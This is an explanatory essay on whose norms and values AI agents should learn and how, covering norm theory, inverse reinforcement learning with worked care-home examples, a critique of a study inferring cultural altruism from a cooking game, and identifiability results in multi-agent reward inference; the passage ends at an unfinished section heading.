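# Whose Norms and Values an AI Agent Should Learn, and How to Find What a Group Shares

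## Norms, values and hierarchies, and what it means for an agent to learn them

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, either in software or through a robot's body. An agent working among people encounters unwritten rules that differ between communities. Researchers in machine learning, philosophy and the social sciences study how it could learn them. Two questions recur in this research: whose norms and values the agent should learn, and whether an observer can infer what a group shares from how its members act, punish, choose and answer questions.

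*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents learn unfamiliar norms, starts with the example of a new staff member's first day at a care home. The newcomer gets no list of rules about where to walk without disturbing the residents, when someone may change the television channel, or how people line up for snacks. They have to work these norms out by watching and by noticing the occasional frown or correction, and a new care robot would have to do the same.

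### Customs, conventions and norms

Suppose the robot notices that most residents spend the afternoon on the south side of the common room. This may be only a custom, meaning that many people do the same thing, each for their own reasons. Each resident may sit there because that side gets the sun. *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* (2016), gives the example of umbrellas, which people put up in the rain whatever their neighbours do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) borrows a similar case from research on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the shared behaviour without any norm.

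A convention is a regular way of doing things that people follow because others do. For example, staff pushing trolleys keep to the left of the corridor, though the right would work just as well if everybody switched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates the standard analysis, by David Lewis, with two diners who want to meet and do not care which of two restaurants they meet at. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both pick the same restaurant and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either restaurant is stable, and nothing about the restaurants determines which one the diners will pick. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is part of what a convention is that people ought to follow it. Lewis thought that conventions merely tend to become norms, because people who expect and prefer conformity will reproach those who depart from it. Margaret Gilbert replied that this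 tendency does not make the "ought" part of what a convention is. For a learner, it is simplest to use the word "convention" whether or not anyone punishes departures.

A social norm is a shared classification of behaviour as allowed or not allowed, upheld by others' approval and disapproval. For example, nobody at the home changes the channel during the evening news, even though the remote control is within reach and somebody would rather watch the football, because the others would object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from conventions on the grounds that following a norm is rarely in a person's immediate interest. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm when they believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think people ought to conform (a normative expectation). Someone who loses those beliefs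 may stop conforming.

The disapproval often takes the form of a sanction, a response that discourages a behaviour, from a frown to exclusion from the group. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) also counts approval as a sanction, and stresses that the offender need not hear the sanction. For example, everyone who hears gossip about last week's channel-changer learns from it. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms raises a real objection to defining norms entirely by sanctions, which is that some norms carry none and people often comply when nobody could catch them. The objection matters less for a robot, which has no access to anybody's sense of guilt and has to use the reactions it can observe.

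Bicchieri points out that the same practice can be a custom in one population, a convention in another and a norm in a third, which makes it hard for an observer to classify. Care home residents might all eat at six because they are hungry then, because they like company, or because latecomers get disapproving looks. To tell these apart, Anagnou and Salge propose removing people's means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether the pattern disappears, then rerunning the community under similar conditions to see whether it ever settles on a different pattern. This works for simulated agents, but a real care home can't be rerun.

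### Values and rank

A value is something that a person or group treats as worth promoting, such as safety, privacy or independence. A value system is the relative importance they give to several values. In his theory of basic values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that almost any action bears on more than one value, so people act on trade-offs among competing values. He adds that people seldom notice their values until two of them conflict (Schwartz, 2022). When a frail resident wants to walk to the garden alone, allowing it promotes their independence but puts their safety at risk. Two homes can prize both values and still differ over who gets to go outside. A list of a home's values would therefore be of little use to the robot without their order of importance.

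*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) treats values as abstract ideals and norms as the concrete rules that follow from them in a given setting. But people also copy norms without sharing the values behind them. The paper gives the example of someone who picks up a workplace's habit of overtime against their own values. So an agent may learn a group's norms correctly and still be wrong about its members' values.

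A hierarchy orders people by rank, which affects what each person may do and who defers to whom. The head nurse can switch off the television to make an announcement, but a trainee who did the same would be reprimanded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that some norms apply only to certain people, such as leaders, and that a newcomer has to work out whom each rule covers and when. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a child who must call an unrelated adult "Mr" or "Mrs" while the adult addresses the child informally. Rank also affects whom people learn from, because they tend to imitate people with success and high standing, which psychologists call prestige bias. A robot with the same tendency would copy the head nurse, including actions that only the head nurse is allowed to take.

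### Rewards, and working back from choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action. The agent tries to maximise the total over time, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that have led to high totals.

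A care home contains other people with aims of their own, so the usual model for it is a Markov game. This consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state from the present state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that, given the present state and the actions, earlier events don't affect what happens next. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in such a game, and each agent's results depend on what the others do.

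A robot carrying afternoon tea from the kitchen to the far side of the common room can take a direct route of 10 steps, which passes in front of the television, or a longer route of 14. It loses 1 point for each step. Li and colleagues give their newcomer a reward of the form *R* = *R*_task − λω, where ω is 1 when the agent draws a sanction and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. If residents object to every crossing and λ is 3, the direct route scores −13 and the longer one −14, so a robot that maximises its reward will cross every time despite the complaints. If λ is 10, it will take the longer route. In this set-up, the agent weighs the penalty for breaking a norm against its task reward, and obeys the norm only when the penalty is high enough.

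The older worry about such agents was that somebody has to write the reward function. Leibo and colleagues recall a well-known example from 2016 of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Rewarding a clean room is easy, but it is hard to write down all the exceptions that people take for granted. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer instead watches people who already know the exceptions and infers a reward function under which their behaviour makes sense.

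In the tea example, the robot could learn by watching human carers. It assumes that they lose 1 point for each step and an unknown *c* points for passing in front of the television. The direct route then scores −10 − *c* and the longer route scores −14. The carers take the longer route, so −14 must be at least as good as −10 − *c*, which means *c* is at least 4. One day a wet floor lengthens that route to 25 steps, and the carers cross in front of the television. Now −10 − *c* must be at least −25, so *c* is at most 15. From these two observations, the robot infers that the carers consider passing in front of the television as bad as walking 4 to 15 extra steps.

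People are not that consistent, so many IRL methods assume that they choose the better option more often but not always, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in reward. If carers go round on 9 ordinary days out of 10, the odds are 9 to 1, so *e* raised to the power *c* − 4 equals 9, and *c* is 4 + ln 9, or about 6.2. If they go round on 99 days out of 100, *c* is about 8.6. If they go round on all 100 days, no finite value of *c* fits best, because every larger value fits slightly better than the one before.

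Even a precise estimate leaves the reason open. The carers may be considerate, or afraid of a telling-off. Whether the available observations could settle which of several explanations is true is the problem of identifiability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues study it in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, refusal leaving both with nothing. They model what the proposer demands as a weighted mix:

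demand = *w* × (demand from own values) + (1 − *w*) × (demand from the norm)

Say the sum is 1,000, the norm is to keep 500, and a player keeps 600. The player's own values might point to 700, with *w* at 0.5, or to 900, with *w* at only 0.25. Watching the player for longer under the same norm would not show which is true. If the norm moved to 600, though, the player would keep 650 in the first case and 675 in the second. To separate values from norms, an observer has to see the same person under more than one norm, or ask what they would do under another.

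### What makes norms hard to represent

Leibo and colleagues argue that language models have made much of the worry about the cleaning robot out of date. An agent built on a language model has already learned from vast quantities of human text that phones matter more than wrappers, and its designer can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This seems right for widely shared common sense, but it does not help much with the evening news or the tea trolley, because no text records what the people in this particular home expect.

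An agent cannot always work out a norm from its purpose. Anagnou and Salge cite surveys of more than 300 Indian villages where labourers farm land for a share of the crop. Neighbours in a village nearly always split the harvest the same way, but villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes might split it quite differently. Even an expert on farming would have to guess the split in a village they knew nothing about.

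Many norms also depend on what has already happened. Whether the robot may step up to the snack table depends on who arrived before it. In the communities that Li and colleagues simulate, some norms depend only on the place an agent enters, but others depend on the time, the agent's own earlier actions, where others are standing or which social group someone belongs to. A reward function in a Markov game depends only on the present state. A designer can add history to the state, such as the order of arrival, but must know beforehand which history matters, and that is much of what the agent was meant to learn.

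What people do can also differ from what they approve of. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms recounts Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though that norm was why they hunted alone. People also misjudge what others approve of. In one survey, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of the others would be. A robot could therefore infer different norms from the same people depending on whether it asked about their own conduct or about everyone else's.

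A norm that people keep perfectly leaves very little evidence. In the earlier example, the carers' record of 100 days out of 100 fits a mild rule, a strict one, or a locked door that the robot has not noticed. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by placing at least one violator in every simulated community, so that there is something to sanction. A real community may have no violators. Leibo and colleagues describe a related gap in what people say they want. Suppose half the residents want the television loud, half want it quiet, and everyone's second choice is a medium volume. People mostly state their first choice, so the robot hears "loud" and "quiet" and never learns that a medium volume would have suited everybody fairly well.

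People cannot state some of their norms, so asking for the rule does not always work. Most can tell when someone is standing too close in conversation, but they give different answers when asked for the proper distance. Sanctions can also be hard to read, even for an expert observer of people. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of one such observer, the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada and misunderstood their repeated warnings against public displays of emotion until they had to resort to stronger ones.

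Differences in rank also distort the estimate. Suppose carers made nine of ten trips with the tea and went round each time, while the head nurse made one and walked straight past the television. Pooling the trips gives the same 6.2 as before, which fits neither the carers nor the head nurse. The carers' nine trips set no upper limit on the cost to them, and the head nurse's single trip suggests a cost below 4. An observer who does not know that rank matters has no reason to separate the carers' trips from the head nurse's.

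### Three questions for every case

Methods for learning a group's norms and values differ so much that comparing their success rates would not be very useful. It helps to identify, for each method, whose behaviour the learner observes, what signal it uses and what it learns.

The choice of whom to learn from matters because a robot that watches only the night shift will learn the night shift's rules, and one that watches only staff will miss what residents resent. It also matters morally, because a local custom may treat some residents unfairly even if the robot learns it accurately. The robot may learn from ordinary conduct, sanctions, choices between options, or answers to questions. It may also learn from the ways the group's members find out which behaviours are punishable, such as gossip or a formal complaints board.

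A learner can recover a reward function, a rule or a ranking of values. A reward function such as *c* ≈ 6.2 predicts what carers will do on similar days but doesn't explain why. A rule such as "nobody passes in front of the television during the news" is easy to check and to apply in another room, but it gives no guidance when a resident on the far side falls. With a ranking that puts safety above quiet, the agent can decide at once to help the resident, but the ranking doesn't help it find the end of the snack queue.

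## Learning two cultural groups' altruism from a cooking game

An agent that learns only from ordinary conduct has to infer what people care about without corrections or explanations. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with a video game about making soup. The players were 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a separate reward function from each group's play. The Latino participants helped the other player more on average, and the agent that learned from them put more weight on helping.

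### The case for learning by watching

The researchers based their approach on how children pick up values. In a statement from the University of Washington, where most of the team works, senior author Rajesh Rao argues against writing one universal set of values into AI, because cultures have their own. Co-author Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist, adds that children learn to share and care mostly from their parents' example, so values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, reports Meltzoff's example of teachers in Seattle and in East Asia who ask an AI how to get on better with their students. The teachers will probably get similar advice, although students in the two places expect different things of a teacher.

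Counting onions in a game also avoids a problem with surveys, where people's answers may depend on whom they compare themselves with. In Springer Nature Research Communities' *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), the psychologist Thomas Talhelm recalls two studies that asked people in China and the United States how much they valued independence. One found no difference, and in the other the Chinese participants valued it more. A possible reason is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so an American who feels more group-minded than other Americans will report being group-minded.

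The comparison with children rests partly on *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), which reports an experiment with 96 infants. An adult stranger dropped pieces of fruit, apparently by accident, and reached for them without success. Of the 48 infants who saw this, all 19 months old, 23 picked up some fruit and gave it to the adult. Only 1 of another 48 did so when the adult threw the fruit down on purpose and didn't reach for it. Infants with siblings gave fruit on more of the trials (by 14 percentage points), as did infants from ethnic backgrounds that psychologists class as "interdependent", such as Asian or Hispanic (by 31 points). Barragan and colleagues urge caution about both effects, because the sample was small, families who visit research laboratories are unusual, and nobody recorded the families' socioeconomic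 status.

Children may also not need to learn generosity from scratch. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) points to research in which younger children have a wider circle of moral concern than older ones. The Max Planck Society's *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* describes helping as a universal part of childhood that local upbringing shapes. If that is right, culture adjusts a readiness to help that children already have. An IRL agent has no such readiness, so everything it learns about helping has to come from the data or its designers.

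### One onion, three rounds

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial game about cooking against the clock. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. A round lasts 60 seconds, and both scores stay on the screen. The onions are close to the stove on the left side but far from it on the right. The chef on the left can leave an onion for the other on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time the chef could spend making another soup.

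The participants did not know that their partner was a computer program. In Round 1 they had the easy side, and the program called for help by showing an exclamation mark on the bridge whenever it walked past empty-handed. In Round 2 the participants and the program switched sides, and the program left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants but not for the rest. In Round 3 all the participants returned to the easy side.

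In Round 1, the Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, or about one onion for every four soups. The White participants shared 0.14, or about one for every seven. A gap this large would be rare if the groups did not differ (P < 0.001). The standard deviations, which measure how much individuals varied around their group's average, were 0.28 for the Latino participants and 0.21 for the White participants.

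To judge the size of the gap, it helps to divide it by the typical spread within a group. Pooling the two standard deviations gives

*s*² = (109 × 0.28² + 189 × 0.21²) / 298 ≈ 0.057, so *s* ≈ 0.24

and the standardised difference is 0.10 / 0.24, or about 0.42. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 83%. A randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 62 times in 100, where a coin flip would give 50. Put another way, knowing someone's group accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much people shared.

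The bell curves are only a rough guide, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions and the standard deviation in both groups is larger than the average. This large spread suggests that many players shared little or nothing and a minority shared a lot. The measure also mixes generosity with speed. A player who gives away one onion and delivers four soups scores 0.25, while a slower player who gives away one and delivers two scores 0.5.

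In the later rounds the groups no longer differed significantly, though the Latino averages stayed somewhat higher. Participants who had received onions in Round 2 shared about twice as many per soup in Round 3 as in Round 1, while those who had received none shared about as many as before. One minute with a helpful partner increased people's sharing by about as much as the groups had originally differed.

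### From onions to a reward function

For the IRL step, Oliveira and colleagues used only Round 1, which they cut into clips. Each clip starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. In 476 of the 2,958 clips (16%), the onion went to the other chef.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages above. At three onions per soup, the remaining 2,482 onions make at most 827 soups, so players shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, more than double even the Latino average. Players who gave onions away but never delivered a soup could explain part of this gap, depending on how the researchers scored them. The difference between the groups may well be real, but the exact rates may not be reliable.

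The reward function is a small neural network that takes in 18 numbers describing the current state of the game and outputs a single number, the reward. The researchers chose what the inputs describe: where the agent is relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, which way it faces, whether it is on the shortest path to the stove with an onion, whether it holds an onion, whether the other chef does, and whether there are onions on the bridge or in the pot.

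The network starts with an arbitrary reward function, and an agent practises the game until it does well by that function. The program then compares how often the agent and the human players pass through each state of the game. It raises the reward of states that the humans visit more often than the agent does, and lowers the reward of states that the agent visits more often. Suppose the humans leave an onion on the bridge in 16 clips out of 100 and the agent does so in 5. The program will raise the reward for an onion on the bridge, and the agent will practise again. This repeats until the agent visits each state as often as the humans do. Like the calculation with the tea trolley, the method assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always.

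The researchers trained four reward functions this way: one for each group and, for comparison, one from examples in which every onion went to the other chef and one from examples in which none did. Both groups' functions gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot, as expected in a game about making soup. The Latino group's function gave a higher value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. On a scale where the player having the onions is worth 1, the other chef having one was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

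The 0.27 is harder to interpret because a clip ends as soon as the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. Any onion the other chef holds during a clip must be an earlier gift or come from that chef's own store. The number may therefore partly reflect the situations in which people chose to share, not only how much they cared whether the other chef had onions.

To compare the agents, the researchers calculated a sharing ratio:

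sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

The researchers first rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1. They then divided the average reward for the steps of carrying an onion to the bridge by the average for the steps of carrying one to the pot. Averages of 0.4 and 0.8, for example, give a ratio of 0.5. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino group's agent, the White group's agent and the agent that never shared. The agent that never shared still had a ratio above zero because some of what it is rewarded for, such as having an onion in hand, happens on the way to both the bridge and the pot.

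### New kitchens and a new task

Such agents could be built more simply by copying each group's moves. Oliveira and colleagues accept that this would also produce one agent per group with that group's average behaviour, but argue that a reward function generalises where imitation does not. If somebody moves the bridge, a copied sequence of steps is useless, but a preference for putting onions on the bridge still applies.

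They tested this in six new kitchens by moving the player, the onion store and the counters. In three kitchens sharing took fewer steps than cooking, in two it took more, and in one the distances were about equal. Without further training, the Latino group's agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. This gives their reply limited support, because the ratio measures what the reward function favours, not how many onions an agent passes. The researchers also did not compare the agents with people playing in the new kitchens.

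In the second test, an agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbour with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay expenses of 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the neighbour receives 2. At each step, the agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

The researchers translated the reward function by hand because this task has no onions. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". An agent gets 1 point for each step on which it has money, plus a smaller reward for each step on which its neighbour does, which is 0.27 for the Latino group's agent and 0.08 for the White group's. It also loses 1 point whenever its own balance reaches zero. Having no money for one step therefore leaves an agent 2 points worse off, because it misses the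 reward and takes the penalty. That is as bad as about 7 steps with a penniless neighbour for the Latino group's agent, and 25 for the White group's.

The Latino group's agent donated more often. Both agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the neighbour had run out, and the overall pattern held when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the odds of a large expense. But the difference in donations is unsurprising, because the researchers had given one agent more than three times the other's reward for a solvent neighbour. They needed to test whether people who like the other chef to have onions also like a poor neighbour to have money, but they assumed this when they matched the two features. They acknowledge that handmade features can introduce bias. They also propose having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean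 the AI is "culturally misaligned".

This weakens the argument against imitation, because a designer could also translate imitated behaviour by hand. An agent that had only recorded that players gave away 16% of their onions could donate on 16% of the steps. The reward function still has an advantage, because it led the agents to give more when they could spare more, which a fixed rate would not do. People can also inspect the reward function and change the 0.27 if they think it is too high or too low.

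### Whether the agents learned a culture

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that agents can learn "culturally-typical behaviors and values" by watching people. That conclusion depends on two large inferences, from the players' behaviour to their values and from a sample of players to a culture.

Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones. Oliveira and colleagues report in an appendix that men shared more than women, an effect they describe as twice the size of the difference between the cultural groups. The Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, so gender doesn't fully explain the group difference. But the agents learned from the clips without any such correction. If men shared 0.1 onions more per soup than women, the difference in gender mix alone would produce about a quarter of the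 gap between the groups.

Suppose the researchers had sorted the same 300 people by gender. IRL would presumably have produced a more generous agent from the men than from the women, but few people would say that the first agent had learned men's culture. IRL finds a reward function for whatever group it is given, and cannot show that the grouping was sensible. Splitting the players at random many times and training a pair of agents on each split would show how often a difference like 0.27 versus 0.08 arises by chance. Another option, discussed later, is to group people by the values they act on instead of by a demographic label.

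The label "Latino" covered anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there, so it could include both a recent arrival from rural Guatemala and a Texan with Peruvian grandparents. The researchers expected Latinos to share more because earlier work describes them as more collectivist, meaning they put the group's welfare above personal gain. Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons* covers a survey of 7,279 people in 55 cultures by psychologists who object to treating Japan and the United States as the models for everyone else.

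A larger study by Talhelm's team, with more than 12,000 people in 100 cultures, casts doubt on the explanation for a different reason. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*, the team argues that standard questionnaires confuse duty towards family and close friends with friendliness towards everyone, and that collectivism consists of the duty. Someone with a strong sense of duty to their grandmother may feel none towards an anonymous chef on a screen. Collectivism in this sense therefore gives little reason to expect the Latino participants to share more onions in Round 1, as they did.

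Even a well-chosen group may have no single way of behaving for an agent to learn. If most Latino players shared almost nothing and some shared a lot, an agent that shares the average amount may match hardly any of them, and the average would poorly predict what the next person does. A care robot that expected each Latino resident to be more generous than each White one would be wrong nearly four times in ten, even on the bell-curve estimate. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), an account from a co-author's university, warns against using the research to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. The warning is sensible, but an agent that has learned only a group's average must rely on it until it has watched the particular person.

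An average is not a norm either. Players could not express approval or disapproval in the game, and the researchers did not ask them what they thought others did or ought to do. The sharing could have been a custom, with each player helping for their own reasons. Oliveira and colleagues list the lack of data on beliefs and intentions among their study's limitations. The clips would look the same whether players wanted the other chef to do well, thought the kitchen was unfair, or were tired of the exclamation mark.

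The effect of being helped suggests that players were following something closer to a rule about returning favours. The reward functions could not represent such a rule, because none of their 18 numbers records whether the partner had helped before. The numbers also leave out the score, the time left and the call for help. If the researchers had trained the agents on Round 3 instead of Round 1, the agents might have been more generous and differed less from each other. The study gives no reason to think that Round 1 represents either culture better.

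Sharing also cost participants no money. The main recruitment platform paid them $2 for about ten minutes, and nobody's pay depended on how many soups they delivered. According to Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, research on everyday kindness has found that helping is more normative when it requires little sacrifice. Oliveira and colleagues think the lack of a payout may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that this difference could change if each onion cost real money. How a task is presented can also matter. They cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. An agent that had watched only one version would have mispredicted how the same men played the other.

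The game tested one value through one choice, whether to give away an onion or keep it, and players had to weigh helping only against the score. The care home has to weigh a resident's independence against their safety, and data on sharing onions doesn't show how to do that. Rao expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture, and suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture before releasing it there. That may work for values that often show in people's behavior. But somebody would still have to decide which features to record, and the reward function will not include a value that none of them captures, however much data the company collects.

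The researchers' 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, proposed that an agent working in a community "should acquire that community's moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The published version is worded more softly, but still argues that AI systems should adapt to a culture by observing its people. It also warns that an agent might learn a community's prejudices along with its values. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filters that would stop an agent from learning or acting on anything discriminatory or illegal. Such filters seem necessary, but their standard has to come from something other than the behaviour the agent observes.

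The scripted partner simplified the learning problem because it behaved the same way towards everyone in Round 1. The researchers could therefore treat it as part of the environment and explain the behaviour in each clip by one person's rewards. Real colleagues respond to each other. A cook may pass an onion out of concern, or because she expects the other cook to pass one back tomorrow. It is harder to determine whether an observer can recover a unique reward when several people interact.

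## Separating concern for others from self-interest in group behaviour

When several people respond to one another, an observer has to work out what each person wants and what each expects the others to do. Multi-agent IRL tries to infer a separate reward function for each person from the group's behaviour.

### One favour, several motives

Suppose that a carer can fetch a towel for a colleague, which costs the helper 1 point of effort and is worth 2 points to the colleague. Let *w* be the weight the helper puts on the colleague's gain, and *g* the pleasure they take in helping, whoever benefits. Then

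net motive = −1 + 2*w* + *g*

A helper with a *w* of 0.6 who takes no pleasure in helping has a net motive of 0.2. So does a helper who is indifferent to the colleague (*w* = 0) but gets 1.2 points of pleasure from helping, after subtracting the effort. If the odds of helping grow exponentially with the net motive, as in the tea-trolley example, both help on about 55% of occasions. So does anyone for whom *g* = 1.2 − 2*w*, including someone who slightly resents the colleague's gain (*w* = −0.1) but gets 1.4 points of pleasure from being seen as useful.

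Expecting a favour in return could also explain the help. A selfish person who takes no pleasure in helping, but sees a 60% chance of getting back a favour worth 2, also gets a net value of −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2 from helping. Watching any of these people for longer will give a better estimate of the 0.2 but won't show where it comes from.

Changing the situation can help tell these motives apart. If the towel is worth 3 to the colleague, the helper who cares about the colleague helps on 69% of occasions, because their net motive rises to 0.8. The helper who enjoys helping and the one who expects a favour still help on 55%.

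Economists have the same difficulty when they study donations to charity. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a fire. A foundation gave money to buy the child books, and the participant could add to it. If a tax moves $1 from the participant to the child's book fund, participants who care only about the books will cut their own gift by the full dollar, while those who also enjoy giving will cut it by less. The researchers calculate that a cut of 80 cents, measured at only one level of the foundation's donation, is consistent with infinitely many mixes of the two motives, including pleasure in giving with no concern for the child.

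They therefore measured the cut at two levels of foundation giving. It was almost a full dollar when the foundation gave little and clearly less when it gave a lot, as they expected from people with both motives. With only the low-level measurement, they would have concluded that people cared only about the books.

### Behaviour that fits many games

Now suppose two carers can each come in early to prepare breakfast or arrive at the usual time. They get 3 points each if both come early, 1 each if both arrive at the usual time, and 0 each if only one comes early. Both outcomes in which the carers do the same thing are Nash equilibria, meaning neither carer can gain by being the only one to change.

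Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a game with these payoffs. They point out that seeing both carers come early every day shows only that, for each carer, coming early is at least as good as not doing so when the other comes early. The remaining payoffs could be anything. In another game that fits, the carers get 2 each if both come early, 0 if only one does and −1 if neither does, so coming early is better whatever the other does. An observer therefore can't tell whether the carers are following a convention, each coming early because the other does, or a custom that each would keep up alone.

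Mistakes make it easier to infer what people want, because they show what happens when people depart from their usual behaviour. Many methods therefore assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone chooses better options more often but not always, given how the others actually behave. A parameter β measures how reliably people pick the better option. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, even under this assumption, behaviour generally reveals only the average reward for each action, weighted by how often the other players take each of their actions.

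For example, suppose a carer has a colleague who comes early on 90% of days. The carer gains 3 points from coming early if the colleague does too and loses 1 point if the colleague doesn't, so the average advantage of coming early is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points. An early riser gains 2.6 points from coming early whatever the colleague does. With β at 1, each comes early on about 93% of days. But with a new colleague who comes early half the time, the carer's average advantage falls to 1 point and the carer comes early on about 73% of days, while the early riser stays at 93%.

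Additional assumptions can sometimes make the answer unique. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for this in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have *m* and *n* options, their noisy behaviour supplies *m* + *n* − 2 equations. Two players with five options each supply 8 equations, but the game has 25 payoffs. If every payoff is a weighted sum of *d* known features, the observer can recover the weights if and only if *d* of the equations are independent, so this game can have at most 8 features. When the condition fails, the paper's algorithm estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the behaviour. The paper also extends the approach to Markov games. The result suits firms competing for a fixed market better than carers on a shift, who can both gain from an early start.

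The amount of noise is also uncertain. If everyone's rewards double and β halves, behaviour stays the same. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers rewards and β together in competitive games, but has to fix the overall size of the rewards beforehand.

### Seeing the same people in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use changes of colleague to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, each person *i* acts on the reward

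*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other members' *r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the person's intrinsic reward, or what they want for themselves, and λᵢ is their level of altruism. A person with a λ of 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as their own, one with 0 ignores it, and one with −1 counts it as an equal loss. If every member has a λ of −1, the group's rewards after this weighting always add up to zero. If all *n* members have a λ of *n* − 1, each maximises the sum of everyone's intrinsic rewards.

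The model assumes that people know one another's intrinsic rewards and care equally about everyone they work with. It also assumes that each person's intrinsic reward depends only on the current situation and their own action, so a person can affect a colleague's reward only by changing the situation the colleague faces next. For example, a chef might leave a tomato within another chef's reach. Altruism can therefore show only in games that last more than one step.

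Villin and Dimitrakakis first prove that observing one group is not enough to identify the reward function, even if the observer already knows everybody's λ. For example, the observer could add a point to a chef's reward for picking up a plate and subtract it, adjusted for the delay, when the chef puts the plate down. This changes the reward function without changing any of the chef's choices.

The main theorem concerns groups of *n* drawn from *n* + 1 people. If the observer sees each person in two sufficiently different groups, the behaviour determines every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. Each group leaves out one person, so any three include everyone at least twice.

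The towel example shows why this works. Suppose the towel is worth 2 to Ben and 3 to Carla, and the helper's net motive is 0.2 with Ben and 0.8 with Carla. Then −1 + 2*w* + *g* = 0.2 and −1 + 3*w* + *g* = 0.8, so *w* is 0.6 and *g* is 0. The same motives would also fit if the towel were worth 4 to Ben and 6 to Carla and *w* were only 0.3. But Ben and Carla also fetch towels for themselves, and they would do so more reliably if towels were worth twice as much to them. The proof similarly supposes that one λ is wrong, then shows that no adjustment to that person's own rewards, their expected future rewards or their colleagues' rewards could hide the error in every group.

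"Sufficiently different" is a technical term meaning that a person's actions lead to different enough consequences in the two groups. If Ben and Carla always did the same things, seeing the helper with both would reveal no more than seeing the helper with one. Villin and Dimitrakakis admit that the condition is hard to check in practice.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same β and that the observer knows it, which could be a problem because some people are more erratic than others. If β varied and people could also care more about some colleagues than others, no amount of regrouping would determine how much each person cares about the others. The observer could assume that Ben's wants are twice as strong, that he is twice as erratic, that he cares twice as much about everyone else and that everyone else cares half as much about him, and all the predictions would stay the same.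 Behaviour alone doesn't show whether one person's wants are stronger than another's, so an observer has to assume some common scale before measuring altruism.

### Estimating altruism in simulated games

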